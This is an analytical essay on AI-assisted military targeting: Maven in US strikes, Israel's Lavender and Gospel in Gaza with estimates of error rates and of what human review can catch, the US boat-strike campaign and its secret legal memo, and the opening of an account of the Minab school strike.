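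Even when officials confirm that they used Maven, a family may not be able to connect the system to a relative's death. On the night of 2 February 2024, American forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone attack on a base in Jordan. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that Maven had helped identify the targets. In Iraq, a strike on a parked car killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. The Pentagon acknowledged in late 2024 that the strike had probably killed two civilians, and it confirmed one man's death in July 2025, according to *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. A general had sent the family a letter of condolence in January 2025, but it did not describe the circumstances of the strike. Al-Rawi's brother said the family received no payment from the American military.

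When Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error, a Central Command spokesperson said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used", but then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes Moore had described. If the second statement is true, the first is weak evidence that AI was not involved, since investigators may have found no indication only because nobody had recorded which strikes used the software. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments, says that none of them examined the technology used to choose the target.

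The secret strike file may therefore contain nothing about the software, in which case declassifying it would not help al-Rawi's family. Recording the software's use should be feasible, since the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced Maven's computer-vision models, has created a standard disclosure for AI-generated intelligence products. The agency's director mentioned this disclosure only after the February 2024 strike that killed al-Rawi, and it is not clear whether the agency was already using it at the time.

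## Lavender in Gaza and the limits of quick human review

Lavender is an Israeli military system that, according to intelligence officers, scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The officers say the army used it to choose whom to bomb in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023. If they are right, Lavender was directly connected to strikes, which nobody has shown for SKYNET. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject their account. Most of the public evidence comes from anonymous soldiers and official denials, but the soldiers gave an error rate and the time they spent on each check. We can use those figures to estimate roughly what quick human review can achieve.

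### Buildings, people and homes

The press has reported on three Israeli systems with different functions. The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other structures that the army believes militants use, and Lavender marks people. According to The Conversation's summary of the reporting, "Where's Daddy?" monitors the people Lavender has marked and alerts the military when they return home.

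A Gospel nomination is wrong if nobody uses the building for a military purpose, and a Lavender nomination is wrong if the man is not a fighter. Even if he is a fighter, a strike on his home can miss him if he has left since the alert.

The Gospel came to public attention first, in November 2023, when the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that it generated targets "almost automatically". A former intelligence officer told them it had become "a mass assassination factory".

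### What the officers described

The same two outlets revealed Lavender on 3 April 2024. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024) relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked directly with AI-generated targets. They said the developers had trained the system on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned what those people had in common, looked for the same features in the rest of the population and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100.

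A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, gives an idea of what such features might be. Writing under a pen name, the commander suggested being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, getting a new phone every few months and changing address often. People fleeing a war also change phones and addresses, so some of these signs probably became weaker evidence once the bombing began.

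One source inside the army who had worked with the data scientists objected that they used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data, a detail Fortune (2024) also noted. A system that learns from the phone records of these workers, who pull people from rubble and fight fires, will tend to give high scores to other rescue workers.

A score puts a person on a list only if it passes a cut-off that someone has chosen. The officers said the number of names changed as the cut-off did, peaking at as many as 37,000. When commanders broadened the definition of an operative, the system began to flag police officers and civil defence staff.

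About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged 90 per cent of them correct. The army then gave sweeping approval to use the lists. After that, officers did not have to find out why the system had flagged someone or look at the underlying intelligence. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was male. The armed groups had no women in their ranks, so a woman's name meant the system had made a mistake.

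Other rules increased the harm caused by a wrong name. The army preferred to strike junior suspects in their homes, usually at night, and with unguided bombs. Abraham reported that in the first weeks of the war, it allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect. If the suspect was actually a police officer with no military role, the strike could kill his family without any military advantage.

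### The military's reply

The IDF answered in a statement that The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups, and said it was not a list of people forces could attack. According to the statement, analysts had to verify independently that each target met the legal definition, and commanders had to assess the expected civilian harm from each strike. The IDF also said it used no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one.

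Much of the IDF's statement is compatible with the officers' account of what they did, because it describes what the directives require. An overworked officer can spend 20 seconds on a check and still satisfy a directive that requires independent verification. A table of names and scores is also a database, however the scores were produced.

The denial that any system predicts who is a terrorist is harder to reconcile with a book the Unit 8200 commander had published. It argued for a machine that would generate thousands of targets and relieve a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving them. The book shows that a senior officer wanted such a machine, but it doesn't show that the army built one.

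The military also argued that its software helps civilians. In a Washington Post report carried by the NZ Herald, it said that its tools had "minimised collateral damage" and made the human-led process more accurate. An intelligence official said that an officer must sign off on every recommendation. Better-organised intelligence could well prevent some mistakes, but showing that the tools helped civilians would require a comparison with strikes planned without them, and the military has not published one.

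### What emerged in 2025 and 2026

Later reporting tried to connect the system to particular deaths. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) investigated strikes, including one on a family named Obeid, whom Lavender had "apparently" killed. The qualifier is necessary because relatives can describe the strike but cannot see how a name got into the target file. In the same article, David Kovar, a specialist who has worked on contracts for the US Defense Department, said that Israel was not really using humans to validate its AI-generated targets. Kovar was an outside expert, so his statement is weaker evidence than another officer's testimony would be.

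More testimony came in September 2026 with *NAZA*, a documentary named after the Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. Its directors, Abraham and Szor (2026), wrote in *‘NAZA’* that they had interviewed 24 soldiers over three years, most of them intelligence officers. Some of this material had already appeared in Abraham's articles, so not all 24 are new witnesses beyond the original six. One officer described hundreds of cases in which he could hear a family going about its evening before he cleared the bombing. The directors also reported that in many cases the target turned out not to be in the house.

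The IDF first responded, on 11 September, that nobody could verify whether the anonymous speakers had served in the army. By 1 October, according to Ben Kimon's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* (2026), it was saying that they usually knew only the early intelligence stages and not the wider process of planning and approving strikes. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that some of them had taken part in final approvals. It also said it had checked their testimony against leaked classified documents, as i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026) reported.

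The most useful official statement came between those two responses. Security officials confirmed to Ben Kimon (2026), in the Hebrew article *The technology at the centre of the NAZA storm*, that the military uses algorithms to "incriminate" targets, its term for establishing that someone may be attacked. They added that at least two people are involved before any strike. The intelligence side prepares the target and an intelligence officer approves it. A commander in the operations branch then approves it for attack, subject to the fire policy at the time. This account differs greatly from the 2024 statement that analysts merely had a database, although the officials did not say that Lavender was one of the algorithms.

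The two sides still disagree about civilian deaths. One man in the film said the army had approved a strike expected to kill 500 people, and the IDF says it never approved anything close to that. It also denies that its directives ever gave automatic permission to endanger a fixed number of civilians, such as 20 for a junior operative. But The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* refers to formulas for acceptable civilian deaths per Hamas official, which the military says were never meant to make approval automatic. So some numbers probably existed, and the dispute is about whether officers treated them as permission.

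Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools in Gaza, including Lavender and the Gospel, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. An introduction to an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), went further, presenting their analysis as showing that Lavender violates the law of war. That is a strong conclusion about a system no outsider has examined. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, cautioned that nobody can fully test the reported claims unless the IDF opens its systems.

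### What does "10 per cent wrong" mean?

The reported 10 per cent is the share of names on the list that were wrong. If it applied to the whole list at its height, 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong there, and the precision was 90 per cent. Responsible Statecraft called the figure a "10% false positive rate", but that term means the share of all non-fighters who were wrongly listed. Gaza had about 2.2 million people, nearly all of them non-fighters, so a 10 per cent false positive rate would have put roughly 220,000 innocent people on the list, about six times as many names as it ever held.

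The actual false positive rate would have been about 0.17 per cent (3,700 out of 2.2 million), almost the same as for SKYNET's first version. Lavender's list could still be far more precise because fighters made up a much larger share of Gaza's population than couriers did of phone users in Pakistan.

Even the figure of 3,700 holds only if the sample represented the final list. If 30 of 300 sampled names were wrong, the true error rate could, by chance alone, be anywhere from about 7 to 14 per cent, or between 2,600 and 5,100 people. Changing the cut-off after the sample was taken could matter more. If the first 20,000 names were 5 per cent wrong and a lower cut-off added 17,000 that were 16 per cent wrong, the whole list would be about 10 per cent wrong. That average would not show that an officer reviewing the added names faced an error rate about three times as high as a colleague reviewing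 the original ones.

The answer also depends on what the checkers counted as an error. The officers said the sample tested whether each person was affiliated with Hamas. Hamas also ran Gaza's government, so affiliation could cover a fighter, a police officer or someone who had left Hamas years before. One officer asked whether a person who helped Hamas without a salary was an operative, but had no clear answer.

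Suppose 3,700 of the 37,000 people Lavender marked had no connection with Hamas and another 3,700 were police, rescue workers or occasional helpers. The error rate is 10 per cent if the army counts the second group as operatives and 20 per cent if it counts them as civilians, although every score is the same. The Red Cross's test of continuous combat function would probably exclude still more people. An error rate therefore means little to an outsider who does not know the designation criteria, and a commander can lower the rate by loosening them.

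As with SKYNET's tests, the check also could not reveal mistakes in the agency's own intelligence, such as an informant's false accusation.

None of these figures accounts for strikes on an empty house or on a family whose supposed fighter was out. If 90 per cent of the names are correct and the man is at home in 80 per cent of strikes (an invented figure), only 72 per cent of strikes hit someone who belonged on the list.

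### What a reviewer can catch

Human review can lower the share of wrong names, but by how much depends on two things. One is the share of wrong nominations that the reviewer catches, *c*. The other is the share of valid ones that the reviewer mistakenly rejects, *r*. If a share *e* of the nominations was wrong to begin with, the share still wrong after review is:

*e*(1 − *c*) / [*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *r*)]

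The table applies this to 1,000 nominations, 100 of them wrong.

| Review | Wrong names approved | Valid names approved | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Catches a tenth of the wrong names, rejects no valid ones | 90 | 900 | 9.1% |
| Catches half, rejects 5% of valid ones | 50 | 855 | 5.5% |
| Two independent reviewers who each do the latter | 25 | 812 | 3.0% |

Checking that the target is male belongs near the top of this table, because it catches a mistake only when the person wrongly named is a woman. The officers described other common mistakes, such as naming a man who shares a name and nickname with a fighter, a fighter's relative, or someone using a phone that a fighter once owned. Most men in these groups would pass the check. To bring the share of wrong names down to 1 per cent without rejecting any valid ones, a reviewer would have to catch about 91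 of every 100 mistakes, which would require looking at evidence the score did not already include.

The last row is relevant to the military's statement that at least two people handle every target. Two reviewers do much better than one only if the second also checks the identification. If the operations commander accepts that the man is a fighter and considers only the timing, the weapon and the civilians nearby, the share of wrong names stays at 5.5 per cent. Intelligence officers do not see the whole approval process, as the IDF says, but legal advisers and collateral damage specialists could do their jobs well and still pass a wrong name, because they assume the intelligence officer has identified the right man.

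A slower review looks practicable for a list of suspects at home with their families, which is relevant to the legal duty to take feasible precautions. At 20 seconds each, one officer could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, the review would take about 6,200 hours, or three five-day weeks of eight-hour shifts for a team of 50. Ten minutes is enough to open a file and look for a second source, though hardly enough for a thorough investigation. The army would also have needed to check only the people it was about to strike.

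The military accepts in at least one case that haste causes mistakes. IDF sources told The Jerusalem Post that the rescue of the hostage Noa Argamani in June 2024 harmed more civilians than planned because a vehicle got stuck and staff had only minutes to respond. The enemy imposed that time pressure, but nothing comparable forced an officer to approve a sleeping man as a target in 20 seconds.

### Fewer mistakes per strike, more mistakes in total

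A system can lower the error rate and still increase the number of people killed by mistake. If a team of analysts approves 50 targets a day without software and 8 per cent are wrong, it makes four wrongful approvals a day. If it approves 400 a day with software and 3 per cent are wrong, it makes 12, three times as many, even though the error rate has fallen by more than half.

In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, Ben Daniel (2026) recounts a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, at which the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, reported 1,500 targets struck. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it was not 5,000, and Halevi replied that the army did not have that many approved targets. By 10 November, after 35 days, the army said it had attacked 15,000 targets. That was more than twice the total for the 51-day war of 2014, or at least 2.9 times as many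 a day. The error rate would have had to fall by at least 65 per cent to keep the daily number of mistakes at the 2014 level.

These were targets of every kind, and nobody has published how many came from Lavender or the Gospel. A higher count of mistakes also doesn't show that the faster system is worse, because the imaginary team goes from 46 valid targets a day to 388, and a commander could argue that this ends a war sooner. That argument is reasonable if the additional targets matter militarily, but it is weak for junior suspects, on whom the army reportedly did not want to use expensive bombs.

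Ben Daniel argues that the law of war examines attacks one at a time, so thousands of individually approved strikes can add up to mass killing that no single approval reveals. Strikes do seem able to add up this way, and an officer who sees one name at a time has no way to notice the total. Ben Daniel also claims that the killing could not have reached this scale without AI, which is harder to establish. Netanyahu reportedly told Halevi to bring down buildings and said, "I don’t care about targets". A government with that attitude might have bombed just as heavily with a shorter target list.

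### Experiments on automation bias

The officers' testimony suggests that people accepted the machine's recommendations too readily, but it cannot establish how much of this was due to automation bias rather than orders, exhaustion or a wish for revenge. Researchers can isolate automation bias in experiments, where they control who gives the advice and know the right answer.

In the largest relevant study, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries with AI industries of different sizes. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, received a recommendation from a human or an AI aid, and could then change their answers. The researchers varied the difficulty of the task and whether they described the aid as highly competent. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which stops researchers from choosing a theory after seeing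 the results.

Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm, while those with a little knowledge relied on it too much. This over-reliance levelled off among people who knew the most. Task difficulty, general trust in AI and the description of the aid's competence also affected how much people relied on it. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make reviewers worse by moving them from suspicion to overconfidence. Telling officers that the system was 90 per cent accurate in a sample could have a similar effect.

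In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024), participants in a simulated drone task distinguished enemies from civilians, then received a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, yet participants reversed their decisions in most of the cases where it disagreed, and their performance got substantially worse.

Neither experiment reproduces an Israeli strike room. The participants in the nine-country study were members of the public, and nobody died if they misjudged an aircraft. Trained officers may be more careful, or they may defer more because a commander has already approved the tool. Participants in both experiments also gave their own judgment before seeing the machine's. Officers reviewing a Lavender list saw only people whom the system had already marked, so they had no earlier opinion to defend, which probably made it easier to accept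 a wrong recommendation.

Deferring to a fairly accurate system can also be rational. Suppose an officer's own 20-second judgment is right 70 per cent of the time, for fighters and civilians alike. If he approves all 1,000 names, he makes 100 mistakes, all of them civilians. If he follows his own judgment, he wrongly approves only 30 civilians but also rejects 270 valid targets, for a total of 300 mistakes. An army that grades him on overall accuracy will therefore teach him to approve everything. Legally, however, the two kinds of mistake are not equivalent, because attackers must treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Training against automation bias will do little if the officer's superiors reward him for agreeing with the machine.

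The army could measure some of this from its own records by counting how often officers rejected a recommendation. If 10 per cent of the names were wrong and officers rejected only 1 per cent of all names, they caught at most a tenth of the mistakes. A rejection rate of 10 per cent would be more reassuring, though officers might have rejected the wrong names. i24NEWS reported that, as of 7 December 2026, the military had not said how often officers overrode its AI tools. The military says it has reviewed hundreds of incidents of unintended civilian harm. *Netanyahu orders investigation and prosecution of Israeli soldiers in NAZA* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the investigation Netanyahu ordered after the film is into the soldiers who spoke.

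## The boat strikes and the secret list of armed groups

Since September 2025, American forces have attacked small boats in the Caribbean and the eastern Pacific that officials accuse of smuggling drugs. The latest known strike, on 5 December 2026, killed two people and brought the death toll to at least 248, according to an Associated Press count cited in Inquisitr's *US military strike kills 2 aboard alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026). Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) reported that the military had disclosed 73 strikes by 30 November, so the 5 December strike was the 74th. At the end of November, the news agency UPI's death toll was three higher than the Associated Press's.

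The US government has classified the full list of groups it is fighting in the boat campaign. The officers who described Lavender were unsure who counted as a member of Hamas, but everyone knew that Israel was fighting Hamas. Southern Command, which runs American military operations in Central and South America, refuses to say whether AI helps find the boats. After the strike on 30 November, it cited "confirmed intelligence" and called the six dead "narco-terrorists", but gave no names, nationalities or exact location.

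### A claimed war with 24 groups

On 25 July 2025 President Trump authorised military force against "foreign criminal groups" designated as terrorist organisations. Eleven days later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered lethal strikes on suspected drug boats, reportedly without requiring forces to identify any individual before an attack. The first strike followed on 2 September. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose advice the rest of the executive branch normally follows, dated its written legal opinion 5 September, according to Judge Paul Engelmayer's *Opinion & Order* (2026).

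The government may have had legal advice before the strikes began. Ryan Watzel, a senior lawyer in that office, stated under oath in *Declaration of Ryan Watzel* (2026) that his colleagues had discussed the advice with other government lawyers several weeks before they finished the memo. He also said that the facts in the memo, some of them in an appended statement, came from National Security Council staff or other officials. According to Raw Story's *Secret DOJ memo justifying Trump's lethal boat strikes*, the New York Times reported that the memo is about 40 pages long and relies on Trump's own words. If so, the lawyers may have relied on Trump for the most important fact, that an armed conflict existed, when he wanted to use the powers such a conflict would give him.

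In November 2025 three government sources described a list of 24 "designated terrorist organizations" attached to the memo. Two of them named some of the groups for The Intercept's *Trump Has a Secret List of 24 “Designated Terrorist Organizations”*. These groups included the Venezuelan gang Tren de Aragua, the Colombian guerrilla group Ejército de Liberación Nacional, several groups affiliated with the Sinaloa Cartel, and Cártel de los Soles, which some experts consider a system of corruption among Venezuelan officials rather than an organisation. Some members of the House Armed Services Committee had not seen the full list.

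The State Department publishes its own list of foreign terrorist organisations, but that list mainly lets the government freeze a group's money and prosecute its supporters, and it does not authorise lethal force. Congress authorised force against those responsible for the September 11 attacks, but Pentagon officials told lawmakers in autumn 2025 that they had no plans to seek a similar vote on the cartels. No public statute therefore defines the enemy, even in general terms.

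The legality of the strikes depends almost entirely on whether the claimed armed conflict exists. In peacetime, a state may kill a suspected smuggler only as a last resort against an imminent threat to life. In an armed conflict, it may attack enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them. A conflict between a state and a group requires an organised armed group and "protracted armed violence" against the state. The Center for Constitutional Rights argued in *Rights Groups Sue Trump Administration for Legal Justification of Deadly Boat Strikes* that no cartel plausibly meets that test against the United States. Just Security's *The Law on Targeting Shipwrecked Drug Traffickers* reports that several prominent law-of-war scholars also reject the claim. These critics seem to be right, at least on the public evidence, because selling cocaine is not an armed attack, even though some of the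 listed groups have fighters and drugs kill many Americans.

Trump has defended the strikes by saying that each boat would have killed 25,000 Americans. At that rate, 74 strikes would have saved 1.85 million lives, many times the number of Americans who die of overdoses in a year. Officials familiar with the memo told The Intercept (2025) that it instead treats the drugs on board as military objectives because selling them raises revenue for the groups. This extends the broad American reading of the law, under which forces may attack objects that sustain an enemy's war effort.

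Even if that argument is correct, it covers only the cargo. A man who carries cocaine for a gang resembles a financier, whom the Red Cross's test treats as a civilian. Unless the crew are fighters, planners must weigh their expected deaths against the military advantage of sinking the drugs. During the first strike, American forces fired again after 41 minutes at two survivors clinging to the wreckage. The argument about cargo is hard to apply to an attack on two men in the water, and the law of war also protects shipwrecked people who have stopped fighting.

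### How a boat becomes a target

After a Pentagon briefing in late October 2025, Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, told The Intercept that under the military's rule, a boat went "the law enforcement route with an interdiction" if officials could not find or show a connection to a listed group.

Suppose a patrol aircraft spots a speedboat heading north at night. Analysts first use informants and communications intercepted by the intelligence agencies to judge whether it is carrying drugs. If they believe it is, they look for a connection to one of the 24 groups. If they find one, a commander may order a strike; if not, the Coast Guard tries to stop the boat, search it and arrest the crew. Two crews doing the same work on the same route could therefore face either a strike or arrest, depending on whether analysts connect them to a listed group.

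Jacobs said the briefers gave little useful information about what counted as a connection or how they showed it. Southern Command told the Pentagon's inspector general that a designation allows it to target a group's "members, affiliates, and vessels" in international waters, according to *Why won’t the Pentagon say if it’s using AI*, in the newsletter The After-Action Report. An affiliate might be a gang member at the helm, a crew the gang hired, or an independent smuggler who paid the gang for permission to leave a beach. On a coast where one gang collects such payments, the last definition would cover almost every smuggler. Publishing the 24 names would not reveal which definition the military uses.

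Military officials also admitted to lawmakers that they do not know the identities of everyone aboard before a strike. Yet a Southern Command spokesperson told The After-Action Report that "every narcoterrorist killed" was an "affiliated member" of a designated organisation carrying illicit material. Both statements can be true under the broadest definition, in which being on a connected boat is enough to make someone an affiliated member. But under that definition the military could never discover that it had killed the wrong person on such a boat, much as in Operation Haymaker, where unknown dead reportedly counted as enemies.

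The military could have been right that every boat was connected to a listed group even if most of the people it killed were not members. The 74 strikes killed 248 people, or about 3.4 per strike. If one member aboard was enough to connect a boat to a group, and each strike killed exactly one member, then 174 of the dead, or 70 per cent, would not have been members.

### The evidence about the dead

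Six government officials told The Intercept in 2025 that they were highly confident that most, if not all, of the boats had been smuggling drugs. They said the intelligence included CIA and National Security Agency reporting from human sources and intercepted signals. Their confidence deserves some weight because two of the six also confirmed the length of the secret list to reporters and were not just repeating the official line.

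The Associated Press investigated the lives of nine of the dead and found that they had been smuggling drugs, but that most were crewing such boats for the first or second time. They included labourers, a fisherman, a motorcycle taxi driver, two low-level criminals and a local crime boss. None was a "narco-terrorist" or a gang leader, according to The Intercept's summary of the findings. The nine cases support the officials' claim that the boats carried drugs but contradict their description of the people aboard. They can't be used to estimate an error rate for the campaign, because all nine came from the same poor area and at least 70 people had died by then.

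Military briefers also conceded to members of Congress that they could not meet the standard of evidence needed to hold or prosecute survivors. The military is therefore killing people on evidence it could not use to detain them. This does not prove that the survivors were innocent, because the government may be unable to use an informant's report in court without exposing the informant. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, doubted that the military was using the same safeguards as in earlier counterterrorism strikes.

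A strike also destroys much of the evidence that could show whether it was a mistake. Jacobs said the briefers gave the impression that they were "not really doing any post-strike evidence gathering". The Coast Guard has seized more than 225,000 pounds of cocaine in the eastern Pacific since August 2025 by boarding boats. The government could measure at least part of the error rate by counting how often boarded boats were carrying drugs when analysts had relied on the same kinds of intelligence they use before a strike. This would test the analysts' judgment about cargo but not about connections to a group, and boats sent for boarding may differ from those the military attacks.

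Outsiders have little other information about the strikes. Officials publish short clips, but in June 2026 the Pentagon cited national security in defending its refusal to give The New York Times footage of several strikes (Lotshaw 2026, *Feds Say NYT Boat Strike Video Request Risks Security Harm*). The government does announce the boat strikes itself, which gives families one advantage over Bilal Abdul Kareem, the journalist who lost his case because he could not show that the United States had attacked him. Two families from Trinidad and Tobago have sued over the deaths of their relatives, with help from the ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights.

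### The court case over the memo

Those two organisations asked for the memo in October 2025 and sued that December, using the same records law that had forced the release of the 2010 memo on killing American citizens. The government withheld the whole document, arguing that parts of it were classified and that it was protected by three privileges, which cover communications between lawyers and their clients, internal deliberations, and communications with the president. The Justice Department (2026) said the memo was advice to help Trump decide and that its writers had no power to make the decision.

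On 30 September 2026, Engelmayer, a federal judge in Manhattan, rejected the first two privileges. He concluded that the Pentagon relied on the memo as "effective law and policy" for the campaign, a phrase quoted in the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale* (2026). That made the memo "working law", and an agency cannot use either privilege to hide the law it is applying. The distinction is sensible, because a lawyer's warning that a minister ignored is only advice, whereas the Pentagon was using this memo to decide what its forces could do.

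The government may still win, because Engelmayer held that the presidential privilege can protect even working law. Officials lose that privilege if they share a document beyond the president's close advisers for purposes other than advising him. Testimony by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had suggested wider access, but the Pentagon's top lawyer said that only a limited group of cleared senior officials and their lawyers had seen the Pentagon's copy. Engelmayer replied that needing to know the limits of his authority does not make a commander a presidential adviser, ABC News reported in *US could be forced to release legal justification for boat strikes* (2026). He ordered the government to give him the memo for private review, name everyone who had seen it, and say when and why.

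The government handed over the memo but asked Engelmayer to withdraw the order for names. It argued that sharing a document within the executive branch could never waive the privilege, and that giving a judge the list of readers would violate the separation of powers. On 27 October he rejected both arguments as "baseless". He pointed out that the order gave the government an easy way to win if access to the memo was as limited as it claimed.

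On 10 November the government filed a further brief and a second declaration from Watzel, according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*. Engelmayer issued an order about that declaration a week later, and the government answered the next day. In the latest known filing, on 20 November, the ACLU argued that these submissions confirmed the presidential privilege did not apply, as Kalmbacher (2026) reported in *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses*.

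Even a complete victory for the ACLU might not reveal the list of groups. The September ruling addressed the privileges but not the separate claim that parts of the memo contain classified facts and intelligence sources. Kalmbacher's *Judge rejects Trump admin excuses for withholding OLC memo* (2026) reports that the two sides had already moved towards a compromise on classified material that could have allowed a redacted release. The public might therefore see the argument for an armed conflict without learning who the enemy is or what counts as a connection.

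The test for waiver also gives officials who want to keep the memo secret a reason to show it to as few of the people applying it as possible, because the claim of presidential privilege weakens as more commanders read it. Engelmayer noted that a commander could follow the memo without seeing it if someone else had passed on its main conclusions. But a summary can easily leave out the memo's conditions and exceptions.

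Watzel's main argument for secrecy was that officials will stop asking for frank written advice if courts can publish it. This concern is reasonable, especially for drafts and rejected options, but it is less convincing here because, as Just Security pointed out, the administration released its legal memo on the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, almost immediately. The two memos may contain different amounts of sensitive intelligence, but that justifies redacting the facts, not withholding the legal reasoning.

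The administration says it has been open with Congress. At a Senate hearing in July 2026, Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said that the head of the Office of Legal Counsel had explained the opinion to lawmakers several times, according to a transcript that the ACLU (2026) sent to the court. Some members of Congress have also read the memo itself, including Himes, who found it unconvincing. But Senator Chris Coons complained at the same hearing that officials had refused to release the memo to him and others in relevant positions, even in a classified setting. Lawmakers can question the legal argument in private briefings, but the families of the dead cannot learn from those briefings which rule the military applied.

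### Did the military use AI?

Nobody has shown that AI helped choose any of the boats, but there is good evidence that Southern Command has a suitable tool. A Palantir product sheet lists the command among the current users of Maven Smart System, which has a component for searching large areas of imagery. According to The After-Action Report, the contractor CACI has advertised a job at Southern Command's headquarters integrating Maven into the command's operations.

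The command has used Maven against smugglers before. Cameron Stanley, its former science and technology adviser, told Katrina Manson that it had used the system to identify a drug-running vessel that officers later boarded. An unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that Maven had helped detect, classify and stop more than three dozen suspicious vessels. The official said the agency could classify a vessel three times faster than a human analyst, but the newsletter includes no figure for how often the classifications are right.

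When The After-Action Report asked whether Maven or any other AI-assisted system had played a role in the strikes, Southern Command declined to answer, citing operational security. It said only that targeting decisions were deliberate and went through joint review. The refusal is weak evidence of whether such a system was involved, since armed forces often decline to discuss their methods.

The closest thing to an official answer came in March 2026, when Senator Kirsten Gillibrand asked General Francis Donovan, the head of Southern Command, to commit to not using AI in a decision to use lethal force. Donovan described the previous night's targeting process: "There were only humans involved. The data was helping us make decisions." His denial that AI made the decision covers only that night, and he did not say where the data came from. An officer could honestly say the same if software had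 drawn a box around a boat and humans had then decided to attack it.

A source familiar with the operations told the newsletter that Special Operations Command was "adamant" that it had not used Maven in the strikes. This denial is more specific, but it is anonymous and second-hand. It also covers only one product and one command, and by February 2026 Southern Command was saying that Donovan had directed the strikes.

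Jesselyn Radack, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, argued that the circumstantial case for Maven's use was strong. Maven was built for work like finding small, fast boats across a huge area of sea from video, radar and satellite images. Radack also pointed to the speed of target identification and the tempo of the strikes, but the tempo is poor evidence. Seventy-four strikes in 15 months is about one every six days, which human analysts could manage without a system designed to process thousands of targets a day. The public does not know how quickly analysts identified each boat. An informant could also have named a boat before it left port, making a wide search unnecessary.

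### Why an accurate boat detector would not be enough

Even if the military did use a detector, and it never mistook a wave for a boat or a fishing vessel for a speedboat, it would establish only that a speedboat was there. To attack the crew as fighters, the military would also need to know that they belonged to an armed group or were taking a direct part in hostilities against the United States. Under its own rule, the military also looks for drugs on board and a connection to a listed group. Aerial images can offer clues about drugs, such as stacked packages or extra fuel drums, but they rarely show who owns the cargo or why a crew member took the job.

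An example with invented numbers shows how little the detector might contribute. Suppose it is right about 99 per cent of the boats it flags, 95 per cent of those boats carry drugs, 80 per cent of the drug boats have a real connection to a listed group, and 30 per cent of the men on the connected boats are members. Then about 22.6 per cent of the men on flagged boats are members on connected drug boats. A perfect detector would raise that figure only to 22.8 per cent. Better evidence about the men themselves would make far more difference, though membership still would not prove that a man had a fighting role.

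Whether an armed conflict exists is a legal question that cannot be settled by a detector's output. If there is none, the crew are criminal suspects, even if the intelligence about their cargo and their gang is perfect, and police may not kill suspects merely because they are sure the suspects are carrying cocaine.

Good detection could weaken the case for a strike. An aircraft that can reliably follow a speedboat gives the Coast Guard more time to reach it, and a boarding party can search the cargo, question the crew and let them go if the intelligence was wrong. In the known uses of Maven against suspected smugglers at sea, officers stopped or boarded the vessels.

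## The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (Frankel, 2026) called it the deadliest reported strike of the war. Unlike in the boat campaign, where outsiders cannot tell exactly whom the United States regards as its enemy, the enemy in Minab was a state's armed forces, and the target was a fixed building that anyone with a recent satellite image could recognise as a school. The mistake is therefore unusually easy to prove, but it is much harder to establish why the building was still on an American target list about ten years after it was separated from a naval base, and whether software was involved.

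### The strike and the death toll

The Shajarah Tayyebeh school stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The bombing of Iran began on a Saturday morning. Saturday is a school day there, and teachers phoned parents to ask them to collect their children. Abdollah Karyanipak, whose sons, aged seven and eight, both died, told the Washington Post that he arrived at about 11:20 and was waiting outside for them when the first missile hit (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*, 2026).

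Airwars (2026) collected accounts that place the strike between 11:16 and 11:20, and the first reports on social media appeared shortly after 11:30. This makes the later time more likely than around 10:45, the time the provincial governor gave. Accounts also differ on whether two or three missiles hit the school. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff moved a group of pupils into the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the next missile hit that room.

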